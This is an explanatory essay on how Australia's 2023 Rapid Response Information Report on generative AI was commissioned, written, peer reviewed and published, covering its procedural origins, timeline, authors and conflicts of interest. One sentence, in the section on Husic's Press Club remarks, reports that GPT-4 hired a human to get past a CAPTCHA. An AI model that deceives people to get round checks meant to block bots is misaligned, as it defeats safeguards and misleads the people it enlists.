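# How Australia's 2023 Rapid Response Report on Generative AI Was Commissioned and Produced

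## What kind of report was it, and where did the procedure come from?

In February 2023 Ed Husic, Australia's minister for industry and science, asked the National Science and Technology Council for a quick expert report on generative AI. Four professors, Genevieve Bell, Jean Burgess, Julian Thomas and Shazia Sadiq, led the writing. The report is dated 24 March 2023, and the office of Australia's Chief Scientist, Cathy Foley, published it on 1 June. *Rapid Response Information Report* (Bell, Burgess and colleagues, 2023) covers the opportunities and risks the new models would bring over the next two, five and ten years, and the strategies other advanced economies had put in place since the launch of ChatGPT.

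Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a request. A large language model (LLM) learns from very large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, text. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. "Multimodal foundation model" (MFM) is the report's term for a general-purpose model that handles several kinds of data, such as text and images.

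### The bodies involved

The National Science and Technology Council advises the Prime Minister and other ministers on science and technology. Under the Office of the Chief Scientist's *National Science and Technology Council terms of reference*, the Prime Minister chairs the Council, the science minister is deputy chair and the Chief Scientist is executive officer. Its members also include the head of CSIRO, the national science agency, and six to eight scientific experts who normally serve three-year terms. The current document is undated, so some of its clauses may be newer than February 2023.

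Any minister may ask the Council for advice. The chair or deputy chair decides whether to accept the request, after the executive officer and expert members advise on whether the Council has the capacity. The expert members then decide how to do the work. They can commission a report or bring in what the terms call "specialist delivery partners", and at least one expert member sponsors each item. In 2023 Husic, as science minister, was also deputy chair, so he was one of the two people who could decide whether the Council would produce the report he wanted.

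The full Council rarely meets. In *Activity report of Australia's Chief Scientist 2021–2024*, Foley (2025) counted 11 meetings over four years, whereas the Council's current terms call for at least four a year. The expert members also meet between sessions, but a minister with an urgent question could not easily wait for the next full meeting, so a separate procedure for such questions makes sense.

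The Chief Scientist is the government's independent science adviser. As executive officer of the Council, she must see that its work program gets done, and her office serves as its secretariat. She may also contribute to the Council as an expert.

The Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA) is a different body, despite the similar name. A learned academy is an independent body of elected scholars, called Fellows, in a broad field such as science, humanities or engineering. Australia's academies do joint work through ACOLA. According to its *Rapid Response Information Report* (2023), ACOLA developed the generative AI report by convening contributions from three academies: those for science, the humanities, and technological sciences and engineering. ACOLA did not mention the academies for the social sciences or for health and medicine.

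The Council commissioned the report, ACOLA convened it, and Foley's office published it with a statement that it did not represent the Chief Scientist's views. *National Science and Technology Council 15th meeting* (2023), the Office of the Chief Scientist's communiqué from the Council's March 2023 meeting, differs slightly, stating that Husic "commissioned" the report and the Council "delivered" it. That wording is probably shorthand, since ACOLA and Foley's office, when it published the report, both said the Council commissioned it at the minister's request, and the terms of reference divide the work in the same way.

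Outside government, the report is often credited to the Chief Scientist or her office. Cowell Clarke's *Generative AI* (2023), a law firm's briefing, introduced it as the report of "Australia's Chief Scientist". The Australian National University's online repository lists it as *Generative AI*, with the Office of the Chief Scientist as both author and publisher. Foley was responsible for delivering the Council's work, and her office published the report. She later listed it among the reports of her term, many of which she said she had commissioned in her Council role. But it is wrong to call her its author, because she was not one of the lead authors and her office had expressly declined to present the findings as her opinion. Citing the report as the Chief Scientist's position gives it an official standing it never had.

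### A forum for the pandemic

The procedure dates from April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when Foley's predecessor, Alan Finkel, convened the Rapid Research Information Forum (RRIF). Finkel chaired the forum and the Australian Academy of Science ran it. Ministers and other senior decision makers would send it questions, and it would answer each with a short, peer-reviewed summary of the evidence, according to the Office of the Chief Scientist's launch announcement, *Research sector answers the Government's call for the best available evidence*. The members included five learned academies, ACOLA, CSIRO, the universities' peak body, the state and territory chief scientists, and two participants from New Zealand.

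The Council's expert members also belonged to the forum, but the forum did not work for the Council. The Office of the Chief Scientist's *National Science and Technology Council sixth meeting* (2020) records that when the Council met on 21 May 2020, it discussed RRIF as a separate body answering questions from ministers. Finkel also chaired that meeting, because neither the Prime Minister nor the science minister could attend.

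The forum's brief on vaccines shows how the process ran:

1. **The question.** Ministers wanted to know which vaccines and treatments in development were the most promising, how each worked, how far along it was, and what its strengths and limitations were.
2. **The asker.** Finkel's office published this in April as one of a list of questions from three ministers, Karen Andrews (industry, science and technology), Greg Hunt (health) and Dan Tehan (education), and in support of the National COVID-19 Coordination Commission. It did not match each question to a minister.
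3. **The authors.** The forum split the question and gave vaccines and treatments a brief each. The Burnet Institute, a medical research institute, files its copy of the vaccines brief under "Cunningham et al."
4. **The time taken.** The forum delivered the brief on 11 May 2020, the date in the Australian Academy of Science's *The most promising vaccines for COVID-19* (2020), and published it the same day. The question was public before the end of April and the forum had only begun taking questions that month, so the work took somewhere between eleven days and six weeks.
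5. **The update.** A revised version followed on 17 June, when 11 candidate vaccines were in clinical trials.

The update, the Rapid Research Information Forum's *The most promising vaccines for COVID-19* (2020), cautioned that research on the disease was moving quickly and that the Forum's briefs summarised "the best available evidence at the time of writing". Each brief therefore carried its submission date. Readers were to read the update together with the original and could contact the Academy of Science with questions.

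For other briefs, it is clear who asked the question. Hunt asked whether monitoring wastewater could give early warning of the virus. Finkel sent him the forum's answer with a covering letter on 21 April 2020, and copied in Andrews and the Chief Medical Officer (Rapid Research Information Forum, 2020). A question about the pandemic's effect on women in science and technology jobs came from Andrews's portfolio. The engineering academy, ATSE, led that brief with the lobby group Science & Technology Australia (ATSE, *Rapid Research Information Forum*, 2020). Most authors were academy members who volunteered. The health and medical academy, AAHMS, described its Fellows as lead and contributing authors who worked with Fellows of other academies and outside experts (AAHMS, *COVID-19 Rapid Research Information Forum*).

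The Office of the Chief Scientist lists 13 briefs. The dates in the Australian Academy of Science's *Rapid Research Information Forum* run from 19 April to 28 November 2020, and at least nine briefs were out by the end of May. Most dealt with the virus itself. Others covered online schooling, the research workforce, take-up of the government's contact-tracing app and public attitudes to data privacy, so the forum had done a fair amount of social science before anyone proposed using it outside the pandemic.

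That proposal came in December 2020, when the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, gave the Australian Academy of Science $400,000 to keep the forum going. In the Academy's *Ground-breaking research forum set to expand with Minderoo Foundation commitment* (2020), its chief executive, Anna-Maria Arabia, said the Academy wanted governments to adopt the model for the long term, "whatever the policy question". However, the forum's list of publications ends three weeks before the grant, although its method survived under another owner.

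### The Council takes over the format

Foley became Chief Scientist in January 2021. At her first Council meeting, on 21 April, she led a discussion of how the Council gave its advice. According to the Office of the Chief Scientist's *National Science and Technology Council ninth meeting* (2021), members wanted the Council to be more flexible and saw a need for "short, sharp, and focussed responses" as well as longer studies. A report on skills for the space industry, dated 1 July 2021, was an example of these shorter responses.

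The new product was the Rapid Response Information (RRI) report, a short, peer-reviewed evidence summary written for the Council to answer a set question. The Office of the Chief Scientist says RRI reports came in with the Council's "refreshed Terms of Reference", but doesn't say when the terms were refreshed. The meetings indicate that the practice changed between late April and July 2021. The Office of the Chief Scientist's *National Science and Technology Council 10th meeting* (2021) shows that the Council was still calling the space report a "pilot" and a draft on 7 July, so the formal amendment could have come somewhat later.

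That first report, the Office of the Chief Scientist's *Rapid Response Information Report* (2021), set the pattern for the one on generative AI. It covered which skills in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) the space industry would need more of, and how universities and vocational colleges could supply them. Fred Menk of the University of Newcastle was the lead expert, with six contributors and nine peer reviewers. The astronomer Brian Schmidt, a member of the Council, sponsored the work and presented the draft to his colleagues on 7 July. Enrico Palermo, the head of the Australian Space Agency, led the discussion.

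Academy of Science staff, including Arabia, supported the report's production. ACOLA does not appear in the credits. The people who had run RRIF were evidently still doing this work, and the list of experts at the back is headed "rapid research information report", which is nearly the forum's old name.

The pilot also showed that independent reviewers can be hard to find in a small field. Its most striking finding was that Australia's space industry used 319 skills and had some shortage of all but nine. That finding came from the SmartSat Cooperative Research Centre, a research consortium whose chair, Peter Woodgate, was one of the pilot's nine reviewers. In their conflict-of-interest statement, Menk and his contributors acknowledged that many contributors and reviewers had worked on the studies cited, but argued that people from so many institutions and fields were collectively independent.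 This defence is fair where the evidence comes from many places, but weaker for the skills figures because, as far as they could tell, SmartSat had the only classification of space-industry skills in the world.

### What carried over, and what changed

The core method stayed the same from 2020 to 2023. A small group of experts wrote a short text for ministers answering one or two set questions, and outside reviewers checked it. The surrounding arrangements changed in stages.

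| | RRIF briefs (2020) | Space report (2021) | Generative AI report (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Ministers and other decision makers | The Council | The Council, at Husic's request |
| Subject | COVID-19 and its effects | Skills for the space industry | LLMs and MFMs |
| Coordinator | Australian Academy of Science | Australian Academy of Science staff | ACOLA |

In 2020 the client was a minister, who put questions to the forum, and the Chief Scientist replied as its chair. From 2021 requests went through the Council, which could decline them and had one of its own members act as sponsor. The range of subjects widened at the same time, from one disease to anything on which the government wanted scientific advice. The move from the Academy of Science to ACOLA, which had been a member of RRIF from the start, came at some point after the pilot and was not part of the original redesign.

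Output fell sharply after RRIF, which published 13 briefs in a little over seven months. Foley's list of published Council reports for 2021 to 2024 has five entries, and only two of them, on space skills and generative AI, are labelled rapid. The Council delivered other reports to government that remain unpublished, so the generative AI report is the second published RRI report but may not be the second one written. Publication also became slower and less certain. The vaccines brief went to government and the public on the same day, while the generative AI report went to government in March and was not published until June.

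RRI reports follow three rules: they rest on the evidence available at the time of writing, they go through peer review, and they typically make no recommendations. RRIF had printed the first of these on its vaccine update. The space report comes close to making recommendations. Its final section discusses how Australia can meet its skills needs, observes that existing programs "lack scale", and suggests that short courses "may offer options", but does not recommend that a minister fund or change anything. The Council could still express its own view separately. According to Foley, advice from the Council to the government accompanied each report.

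## How did the request come about, and how was the report finished in weeks?

In February 2023 officials at the Department of Industry, Science and Resources sent Husic, their minister, a brief marked "Urgent" that called for a "rapid response" on ChatGPT. Capital Brief's *How ChatGPT set off alarm bells inside the Albanese government* (2023) made the brief public, using emails the news site had obtained under freedom of information. The officials wrote that community awareness of generative AI had grown since ChatGPT's launch. They noted two worries in the media coverage, job security and the integrity of academic credentials.

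Capital Brief dates the brief to Parliament's first sitting fortnight of the year. MPs had just returned to Canberra when Intermedium's *Other government ICT and digital news* (2023) came out on 7 February, so the department must have sent the brief between about 6 and 17 February.

Other officials were preparing for questions about ChatGPT at the same time. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and ChatGPT* (2023), a set of prepared answers at the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), is time-stamped 13 February. Senate estimates hearings, where senators question officials about spending and administration, were due that week. The answers dealt almost entirely with whether PM&C itself used ChatGPT (it did not) or might one day, whereas the industry department was asking its minister to act.

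### What Husic said in March

Husic disclosed his request at the National Press Club on 22 March. The official transcript has no date, but the host said the AUKUS submarine deal had been announced "last week", and Brookes reported in *Govt's tech advisory council finalising AI plan* that Husic spoke on a Wednesday. The deal was announced on 14 March, and the Wednesday of the next week was the 22nd.

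Husic disclosed the request while answering a reporter in *Q&A at the Science Meets Parliament National Press Club address, ABC News*. Paul Karp of The Guardian observed that the latest version of ChatGPT could explain memes and had hired a human to get past a CAPTCHA, the test websites use to keep out bots. He asked what the government was doing about the harms of AI, and whether Husic supported an inquiry or an international convention. Husic replied that "quietly, about a month ago", he had asked the Council to look into the technology. Genevieve Bell, a member of the Council, was heading the work, and he expected the report "shortly".

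Counting back a month puts the request around 22 February. ACOLA and Foley's office also date it to February, without naming a day. Since "about a month" is approximate, the request could have come a week or more earlier or later.

### Who had the idea?

The department's brief probably came first, by somewhere between a few days and two weeks, but the evidence doesn't establish that officials proposed the report and Husic agreed. In the wording that Capital Brief quoted, "rapid response" may have meant a Rapid Response Information (RRI) report, or simply that the government should act quickly. Ministers' offices also ask for briefs, so an urgent brief may result from a minister's interest rather than create it. Husic was already interested in the subject, and told the Press Club that he had been urging governments to think about the ethics of AI more than five years earlier.

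Foley had also raised the possibility of a report in public before the department wrote to Husic. *Chief scientist warns government to get on top of ChatGPT quickly* (Van Leeuwen, 2023), published in the Australian Financial Review on 30 January, reported comments she had made at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. According to the summary in Public Spectrum's *Chief scientist warns government on ChatGPT*, she said she expected the government to ask her office for a report on AI and its implications. She said that when the government had a question, she would go to the research community, get "the best and brightest" to help, and send back a very short answer, "1500 words flat", for ministers to use as they liked.

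A week or more before the urgent brief, Foley, who was responsible for delivering the Council's work, had already told a national newspaper that a request was likely and how she would meet it. Her office also belongs to the industry portfolio, where Husic was the minister. That makes her at least as plausible a source of the idea as the department, although nothing shows that she proposed it to Husic directly. The documents do show that Husic made the formal request.

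### The two questions

The authors had two questions to answer. In substance, as given on the publication page for Bell, Burgess and colleagues' *Generative AI Rapid Research Information Report* (2023), they were:

1. Over the next two, five and ten years, what opportunities and risks will come from applying LLMs and MFMs?
2. What are some examples of strategies that other advanced economies have adopted since the launch of models like ChatGPT, to deal with the opportunities and effects of AI?

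The question about opportunities and risks covers every use of the models in every part of the economy, up to ten years ahead, although ChatGPT had been on the market for only about three months. The question about other countries is much narrower. It is limited to examples of strategies adopted since ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, less than four months before the report was finished. The United States' AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, qualifies. Read strictly, the question excludes the European Union's AI Act, the most developed regulatory plan anywhere, because the European Commission had proposed it in 2021. Italy's data privacy regulator ordered a ban on ChatGPT on 31 March, a week too late for the report.

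Husic described a wider brief to the Press Club than the two published questions. He said he had asked the Council to consider how the technology had reached this point, how it would evolve, what the implications were and "how Governments should respond". The published questions cover the technology's future over ten years and its opportunities and risks, but not its history. The largest difference concerns the government's response, because the authors were to describe what other countries had done, whereas Husic spoke of advice on what governments ought to do.

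He was answering without a script and may have been summarising loosely. But the difference would also make sense if a minister made a broad request and the Council then fitted it to the RRI format, which typically makes no recommendations. Foley's office published the questions without saying who wrote them. If Husic did want advice on how to respond, it belonged in the Council's separate advice to the government.

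Neither of the two questions asked for a plan or a framework, but the wider description led people to expect one. Brookes's headline for InnovationAus, a technology policy news site, called the coming document an "AI plan", and he wrote that the experts were examining a potential government response. The Australian Information Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, welcomed what Brookes described as movement on an AI framework.

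### Three and a half weeks of writing

No published schedule shows when the authors started or when each draft was due, but the report's references give some indication. They list the date each online source was accessed, and those dates run from 28 February to 24 March, a span of 24 days. The report also covers three launches from the second half of that period: OpenAI's GPT-4 on 14 March, Ernie Bot from the Chinese company Baidu on 16 March, and Google's Bard on 21 March.

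Husic most likely asked in the second half of February, and the authors were probably at work by the end of the month and kept adding material until almost the last day. This inference rests on access dates in the references, which show only when somebody opened a web page. Authors sometimes reopen every link just before they finish, which would hide earlier work, and the first few days of planning and recruiting would leave no trace in the references. Even so, the latest plausible start is 28 February, and if the request followed the department's brief, the whole job took at most about six and a half weeks.

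That pace was possible partly because the Council already had a format and a method. As deputy chair, Husic could also accept his own request without waiting for the Prime Minister. ACOLA could call on three academies at once, and according to ADM+S, a research centre to which two of the lead authors belonged, the report drew on 24 expert contributors and seven peer reviewers. The questions were about risks and examples from abroad, and a group that size could assemble evidence on these far more quickly than it could have agreed on what Australia should do.

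Peer review is the hardest step to fit into this timetable. On 22 March Husic said the work "will be tested by colleagues" and would be peer reviewed. If review had not yet begun, the reviewers had at most two days before the date on the document. Review was probably already under way, and Husic was describing the procedure in general terms. But the mention of Bard shows that the authors were still changing the text on 21 March or later, so the reviewers may not have seen every sentence that went to the government.

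### From delivery to publication

The finished report is dated 24 March. Bell presented the findings on 29 March at the Council's 15th meeting, in Canberra. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, opened the meeting, and Husic attended. According to the communiqué, Australia's Chief Scientist's *National Science and Technology Council* (2023), Bell outlined recent developments in generative AI and drew attention to business models, ethical considerations and the lack of transparency about where the AI models' data comes from. Members then discussed productivity, future jobs, misinformation and regulation.

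The department's brief had raised two worries, jobs and academic credentials. The communiqué's summary of the discussion does not mention credentials. It does mention regulation, so the Council talked about how government might respond, even though the questions given to the authors had not asked for proposals. The communiqué does not mention any decision about the report or any plan to publish it.

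Foley's office released the report on 1 June. Cowell Clarke's briefing gives that date, and it matches the statement ACOLA issued the same day, which the engineering academy posted on its website (ATSE, 2023). Digital Policy Alert's *Australia*, an entry in a database that tracks technology regulation, wrongly states that the Council published the report on 24 March. The document carries that date, but the public could not read it for another ten weeks. The entry also describes the report as covering the use of the models "in learning technologies", which wrongly suggests that its subject is education, because the official wording uses "learning technologies" to mean the models themselves.

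| Date (2023) | Event | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Foley's expectation of a request appears in the press | van Leeuwen |
| About 6–17 February | Department sends Husic its urgent brief | Capital Brief, with Parliament's return from Intermedium |
| Around 22 February | Husic asks the Council for the report | Inferred from "about a month ago" (Husic) |
| 28 February–24 March | Authors consult their online sources | Access dates in the report |
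| 22 March | Husic discloses the request | Inferred from Husic and Brookes |
| 24 March | Date on the document | The report |
| 29 March | Bell presents the findings to the Council | Australia's Chief Scientist |
| 1 June | Foley's office publishes the report | Cowell Clarke |

There was therefore a 69-day wait before the report was published, nearly three times as long as the 24 days covered by its access dates. Foley's office gave no reason for the delay on the publication page, and no minister or official seems to have given one elsewhere. Husic had not promised to publish the report. At the Press Club he said only that it would help inform policy work, which it could do without being published.

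The best guess is that the government held the report back to release it with the industry department's discussion paper on safe and responsible AI, which came out on the same day. Foley's office linked to the paper from the report's page, and ACOLA welcomed both in one statement. The discussion paper's timing was still open late in the autumn. In a brief for the May estimates hearings, PM&C officials prepared a line announcing its release and typed "XX XX 2023" for the date. Their table of AI work across government covered six agencies and did not mention the Council's report, although Husic had spoken about it on television in March. This evidence is consistent with a planned joint release, but it would also fit slow clearance, or a government that saw no hurry once ministers had their copies.

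Senators had a chance to ask about the report on the day it was published, when the Senate Economics Legislation Committee held an estimates hearing on the industry portfolio. The committee's *Proof Committee Hansard* (2023) lists Foley among the witnesses and places her office under the science program. When the committee broke at 4.42 pm, the chair, Senator Walsh, said it would return with that program. At 5.11 pm Walsh told senators that the committee had finished with the Office of the Chief Scientist, and moved on to resources.

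## Who wrote and reviewed it, and how were they chosen?

An anthropologist, two media scholars and a computer scientist led the writing of the report. Another 24 people contributed to it and seven reviewed it, for a total of 35.

### The lead authors

| Lead author | Post in 2023 | Field | Fellow of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Bell | Distinguished Professor and director of the School of Cybernetics, Australian National University (ANU) | Cultural anthropology | Humanities academy; technology and engineering academy |
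| Jean Burgess | Professor, Queensland University of Technology (QUT); associate director of ADM+S | Digital media | Humanities academy |
| Julian Thomas | Professor, RMIT University; director of ADM+S | Media and communications | Humanities academy |
| Shazia Sadiq | Professor, University of Queensland | Computer science | Technology and engineering academy |

ADM+S is the Australian Research Council's Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, which is spread over several universities.

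Bell spent 18 years in Silicon Valley, where she built up social science and design research at the chipmaker Intel, according to her biography in *The effective and ethical development of artificial intelligence* (Walsh, Levy and colleagues, 2019), an earlier ACOLA report that she co-wrote. She moved to ANU in 2017 to head a new institute on managing AI and data. She had also represented Australia in an international partnership on the responsible use of AI, Brookes reported.

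Burgess has written books on YouTube and Twitter, and so had studied how a new online product changes once millions of people use it. Thomas is best known for the Australian Digital Inclusion Index, which measures how well different groups can access, afford and use the internet. Walsh and colleagues had suggested the index as one way to tell whether AI was making Australians better off. Sadiq works on data quality and data management, which are directly relevant to what a model is trained on. She was the only computer scientist of the four, and she does not specialise in designing language models.

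### What is known of the selection

ACOLA's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) describes how the organisation normally runs a project. ACOLA and the funder agree on the scope, and ACOLA then convenes an expert working group of academy Fellows and others. That group decides which areas need analysis and balances conflicting opinions and evidence. The reviewers are Fellows and "appropriate industry and government experts". The working group and ACOLA's board then settle the final text, incorporating comments from the reviewers and the sponsor. An in-depth study takes six to twelve months, while a "rapid" analysis takes weeks or a few months.

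In its list of recent expert panels, ACOLA names a panel for each of four other projects, on energy, disability, research assessment and science in the Northern Territory. Each of those panels has Fellows from at least four of the five academies. But for the generative AI report, ACOLA names the four lead authors, who came from two academies, and gives only totals for everyone else. No lead author was listed as a Fellow of the Academy of Science, although that academy was one of the three behind the report and supplied two of the six project managers ACOLA lists.

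The annual report, the project page and the academies' announcements don't give criteria for choosing the authors or explain who approached whom. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Why the humanities are essential to artificial intelligence* says only that its Fellows "co-led" the work, which is true of three of the four.

The Council probably turned to Bell first. Its expert members decide how to carry out a request, and of the six Brookes listed in March 2023, Bell was the only one whose main work concerned AI. The others were an astronomer, a burns surgeon, a mathematician and two biologists. Burgess and Thomas already ran a research centre together and were Fellows of the humanities academy, to which Bell also belonged. Bell, ACOLA or the academy's staff could have suggested them.

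### Contributors and reviewers

ADM+S names nine of its own researchers among the contributors and reviewers. Eight were contributors and one, Karen Yeung, was a reviewer.

| ADM+S researcher | University | Field |
|---|---|---|
| José-Miguel Bello y Villarino | Sydney | Law |
| Kimberlee Weatherall | Sydney | Law |
| Christine Parker | Melbourne | Law |
| Nicolas Suzor | QUT | Law |
| Aaron Snoswell | QUT | Machine learning |
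| Dang Nguyen | RMIT | Media and communications |
| Haiqing Yu | RMIT | Media and communications |
| Jason Potts | RMIT | Economics |
| Karen Yeung (reviewer) | Birmingham, UK | Law |

One research centre therefore supplied two of the four lead authors, eight of the 24 contributors and one of the seven reviewers, or 11 of the 35 people. Half of its contributors were lawyers, which suits a report that had to compare national strategies and regulation, and only one had a background in building AI systems. A count by university would not show this concentration, because the eight contributors worked at four universities and Yeung was overseas.

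The University of Queensland, where Sadiq worked, supplied another group of contributors. The Australian Institute for Machine Learning in Adelaide supplied people who develop AI for a living. ANU philosopher Seth Lazar also contributed. *Expert Contribution to ACOLA Rapid Research report on Large Language Models*, from his research group, MINT Lab, described the contributors as experts "from different disciplines working with AI from around Australia". That description is fair, but all four lead authors' universities supplied contributors, as one would expect if the lead authors, with a few days to recruit, started with people they already knew.

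Yeung's independence is the hardest to judge. She is a leading scholar of how governments regulate technology, and because she worked in Birmingham, she was not competing for Australian grants and posts. But ADM+S counts her as one of its researchers, and two of the report's authors ran ADM+S. This is not evidence that she reviewed their work leniently, and six other people also reviewed the report. Still, a reader who saw only "University of Birmingham" beside her name would think she was more distant from the authors than she was.

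### Bell's seat on the Council

Bell sat on the Council that commissioned the report, led its authors, and then presented the findings to the Council. Husic had said publicly, at the National Press Club, that a Council member was heading the work. But when the report came out, ACOLA, ADM+S and the humanities academy all named Bell as a lead author without mentioning her seat. ATSE's *Learned Academies deliver Rapid Response Information Report on Generative AI* (2023) did the same and called the report "independent".

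Schmidt sponsored the 2021 report on space skills for the Council, and Menk, who was not a Council member, led the writing. Bell, who led the writing of the 2023 report, was a Council member. It is not public whether she was also its sponsor.

There are good reasons not to make too much of Bell's membership of the Council. The report was meant to set out evidence without making recommendations, so she had no Council policy to defend. She led the work with three other people, and seven reviewers read the report. A Council member who knew what ministers wanted to know could also save the authors time, which they were short of.

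Bell's dual role as a contributor and Council member is a problem because the procedure separates the evidence, which outside experts write, from the Council's own advice to the government. Here the Council was relying on one of its own members for the evidence it would use in its advice. Under ACOLA's usual procedure the sponsor also comments on the draft, which would have meant Bell's colleagues on the Council commenting on her work. Stating her membership beside her name would have dealt with most of the problem. It would also be useful to know whether she took part in preparing the Council's advice.

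ACOLA had its own reason to keep the Office of the Chief Scientist happy, because early in 2023 the Office also commissioned it to review how research assessment affects researchers' careers. Repeat business is normal for a body that advises governments, and ACOLA's member academies have reputations to protect. But the repeat business means that "independent" describes the authors' freedom to reach their own findings better than it describes ACOLA's relationship with the Office.

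### Experts who reviewed their own field's work

According to the report's conflict-of-interest statement, contributors and reviewers had often worked on the studies the report cited. This is nearly unavoidable, because the people best able to summarise Australian research on AI and society are those who did it. A rule against citing one's own work would have excluded either these experts or their studies.

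Authors may give too much weight to studies they know, and reviewers may fail to question results they helped produce. Menk's team defended its process in 2021 by arguing that a varied group is collectively independent. That defence is weaker for the generative AI report because 11 of the 35 people shared a research centre. But it is stronger in another respect, because much of the evidence on large language models came from American companies and universities, and few of these Australians were involved with them.

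Disclosing links to cited studies also doesn't tell readers that Bell, one of the authors, belongs to the body that ordered the report. Readers can check the reference list for an author's name, but it doesn't show membership of that body.

### For and against using people they knew

The most obvious argument for drawing on an existing network is that it saved time. Burgess and Thomas could ask eight colleagues whose strengths they already knew, whereas an open call for experts would have used up much of the 24 days in which the authors consulted their sources.

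Australia also has a small pool of people to choose from, so some of the same names would probably have come up whoever did the choosing. Suzor, who contributed to the 2023 report, had already helped ACOLA with its 2019 report, *The Effective and Ethical Development of Artificial Intelligence*. Matthew, Guihot and Suzor (2019) wrote a paper for it on how people might appeal against decisions made by algorithms. Anton van den Hengel, the founding director of the Adelaide machine learning institute, wrote one of that report's two papers on machine learning.

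The academies' own defence is the breadth of expertise involved. ACOLA's statement of 1 June, which ATSE posted, credited the lead authors and contributors with "a multidisciplinary assessment of these technologies". The Australian Academy of the Humanities went further. It warned that language models could amplify misinformation, and argued that scientists could not solve that problem alone. The argument is partly advocacy, since the academy exists to promote the humanities and asked in the same article for them to have a larger role in AI education. But it is sound for most of what the minister wanted to know, because questions about jobs, law, trust and other countries' strategies are not engineering questions.

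There was little public criticism of the choice of experts, and the bluntest came from an anonymous reader, "Digital Koolaid", in a comment on Brookes's March 2023 article. The reader went through the Council's members by profession, concluded that, apart from the mathematician's work, there was "not much AI in there", and asked why governments keep consulting "people from anthropology, astronomy, plastic surgery" about things outside their fields. The comment attacked the Council's membership before ACOLA had published the names of the other lead authors, and it ignored Bell's two decades of work on computing. It mostly fails as a criticism of the finished report, because the contributors included machine learning researchers.

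None of the four lead authors had trained large AI models. The authors had to judge opportunities and risks two, five and ten years ahead, which depends on how fast the models improve. In early 2023, people who trained large models had information on this that almost nobody else had, including results from systems their companies had not yet released. Australia had no developer on the scale of OpenAI or Google, so recruiting such people would have meant asking foreign companies with a commercial interest in the answer. The authors could have taken written evidence from them and allowed for that interest when weighing it, as ACOLA did in 2019.

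A shared outlook among the contributors is harder to show. ADM+S studies the social effects of automated systems, and researchers who chose that subject may be quicker to notice harm and the need for rules than commercial promise. The centre also had a stake in being heard. Burgess told ADM+S that it was "incredibly gratifying" to have helped inform the government's approach to AI regulation. But the centre's contributors included an economist, and two thirds of all contributors came from elsewhere. The mix of contributors is a reason to check the report for a slant, but it does not show that there is one.

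### What a slower commission looked like

The Council and then Chief Scientist Alan Finkel had already commissioned one expert report on AI from ACOLA. The first scoping workshop took place on 22 September 2017, and ACOLA (2019) released the report 22 months later, on 29 July 2019.

| | 2019 report | 2023 report |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 22 months, from first workshop to release | At most about six and a half weeks, from request to finished document |
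| Lead authors | 7 | 4 |
| Lead authors' academies | All five | Two |
| Lead authors with posts in industry | 2 (Intel and IBM) | None |
| Other expert input | About 70 written submissions and three workshops | 24 contributors |
| Reviewers | 3 | 7 |

Walsh and colleagues were a more varied group. The two chairs were Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, and Neil Levy, a philosopher. Bell served alongside a sociologist, a second philosopher, a burns surgeon and Iven Mareels, an engineer who ran IBM's Australian research laboratory. Bell is the only one of the seven who was also a lead author in 2023.

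ACOLA used the extra time mainly to gather evidence. It asked experts for papers, and the submissions covered subjects from mining and farming to Indigenous data sovereignty (Indigenous peoples' control over data about themselves). Google Australia wrote on employment, the bank Westpac on financial technology, and the Australian Human Rights Commission on human rights. The authors held a workshop in August 2018 to bring the submissions together. Drawing on this larger body of evidence, they even proposed an independent national body to lead on AI.

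The 2019 report took longer to produce but had only three reviewers, fewer than half as many as the rapid report. They were less closely connected to the authors, however. None worked at the same institution as any of the seven authors, and two were based overseas, in Cambridge and Auckland. ACOLA asked the reviewers to declare any conflicts of interest and made clear that they were not endorsing the findings.

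It also did not remove the reliance on familiar people. Levy, Mareels, the sociologist Anthony Elliott and the philosopher James Maclaurin each wrote or co-wrote a submission to their own report, and Bell's institute at ANU sent another. The client was also involved. Finkel took part in the workshops, and ACOLA's *The effective and ethical development of artificial intelligence*, the project's web page, lists his office as a stakeholder, along with two government departments that helped pay for the work.

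## What did the speed cost, and what did government do with the report?

Bell and colleagues told ministers that it was "almost impossible" to forecast the opportunities of generative AI over the next decade. Their reasons, quoted in iTnews' *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation*, were "the speed of innovation, quantum of investment and lack of technical information". They sorted the risks into three classes: faults in the technical systems, harm in particular settings where people use them, and effects on society and the economy as a whole. Most of the leading models, and the computing power behind them, were in other countries, and Australia's core capacity was relatively weak. They only briefly mentioned existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or something comparably bad.

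Nobody could therefore give much of an answer for the longest of the Council's three periods. More time would not have helped much, because the missing information was inside the companies that built the models, and a slower study could not have forced them to release it. The negative effects of the speed are easier to see in the details.

### Two mistakes in the text

The Rapid Response Report states that GPT-4 "will be trained on 100 trillion parameters". This wording is wrong because models are trained on data, and parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The figure was also unsupported, since the report's own footnote states that the size of GPT-4 is unknown. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so a model with 100 trillion would be about 570 times as large.

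The authors probably wrote the sentence before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, which would explain the future tense. At that time, the 100 trillion figure was a popular rumour online. The report is dated ten days after the release and covers it, but the authors probably added the footnote later without revising the sentence.

The other mistake affects a finding that matters more to ministers. To support its claim that Australia's core capacity is relatively weak, the report cites a paper on low-code software, which lets businesses build applications with little programming (reference 34). A paper on that subject is not evidence of how well a country can build LLMs. The citation may be misnumbered, because adding or removing a reference late in the work changes the number of every one after it. But a reader can't tell which source the authors meant to cite, or whether they had one.

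The claim is plausible, but a minister deciding whether to pay for a national model would want to know which countries the authors were comparing Australia with when they wrote "relatively weak", and whether they were counting researchers, publications or computers. Without a working citation, the finding rests on the authors' judgement. They were well qualified to make it, but they worked at universities that could gain from any money spent on fixing the weakness.

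None of the main findings depends on the size of GPT-4, and two errors are not many for a report written in a few weeks. They do show the limits of the peer review. Seven experts read the report, but reviewers tend to concentrate on the argument and seldom look up every reference. A careful fact-checker could probably have found both errors in a day. Even if ministers needed their copies in March, the long wait before publication left time to check the public version.

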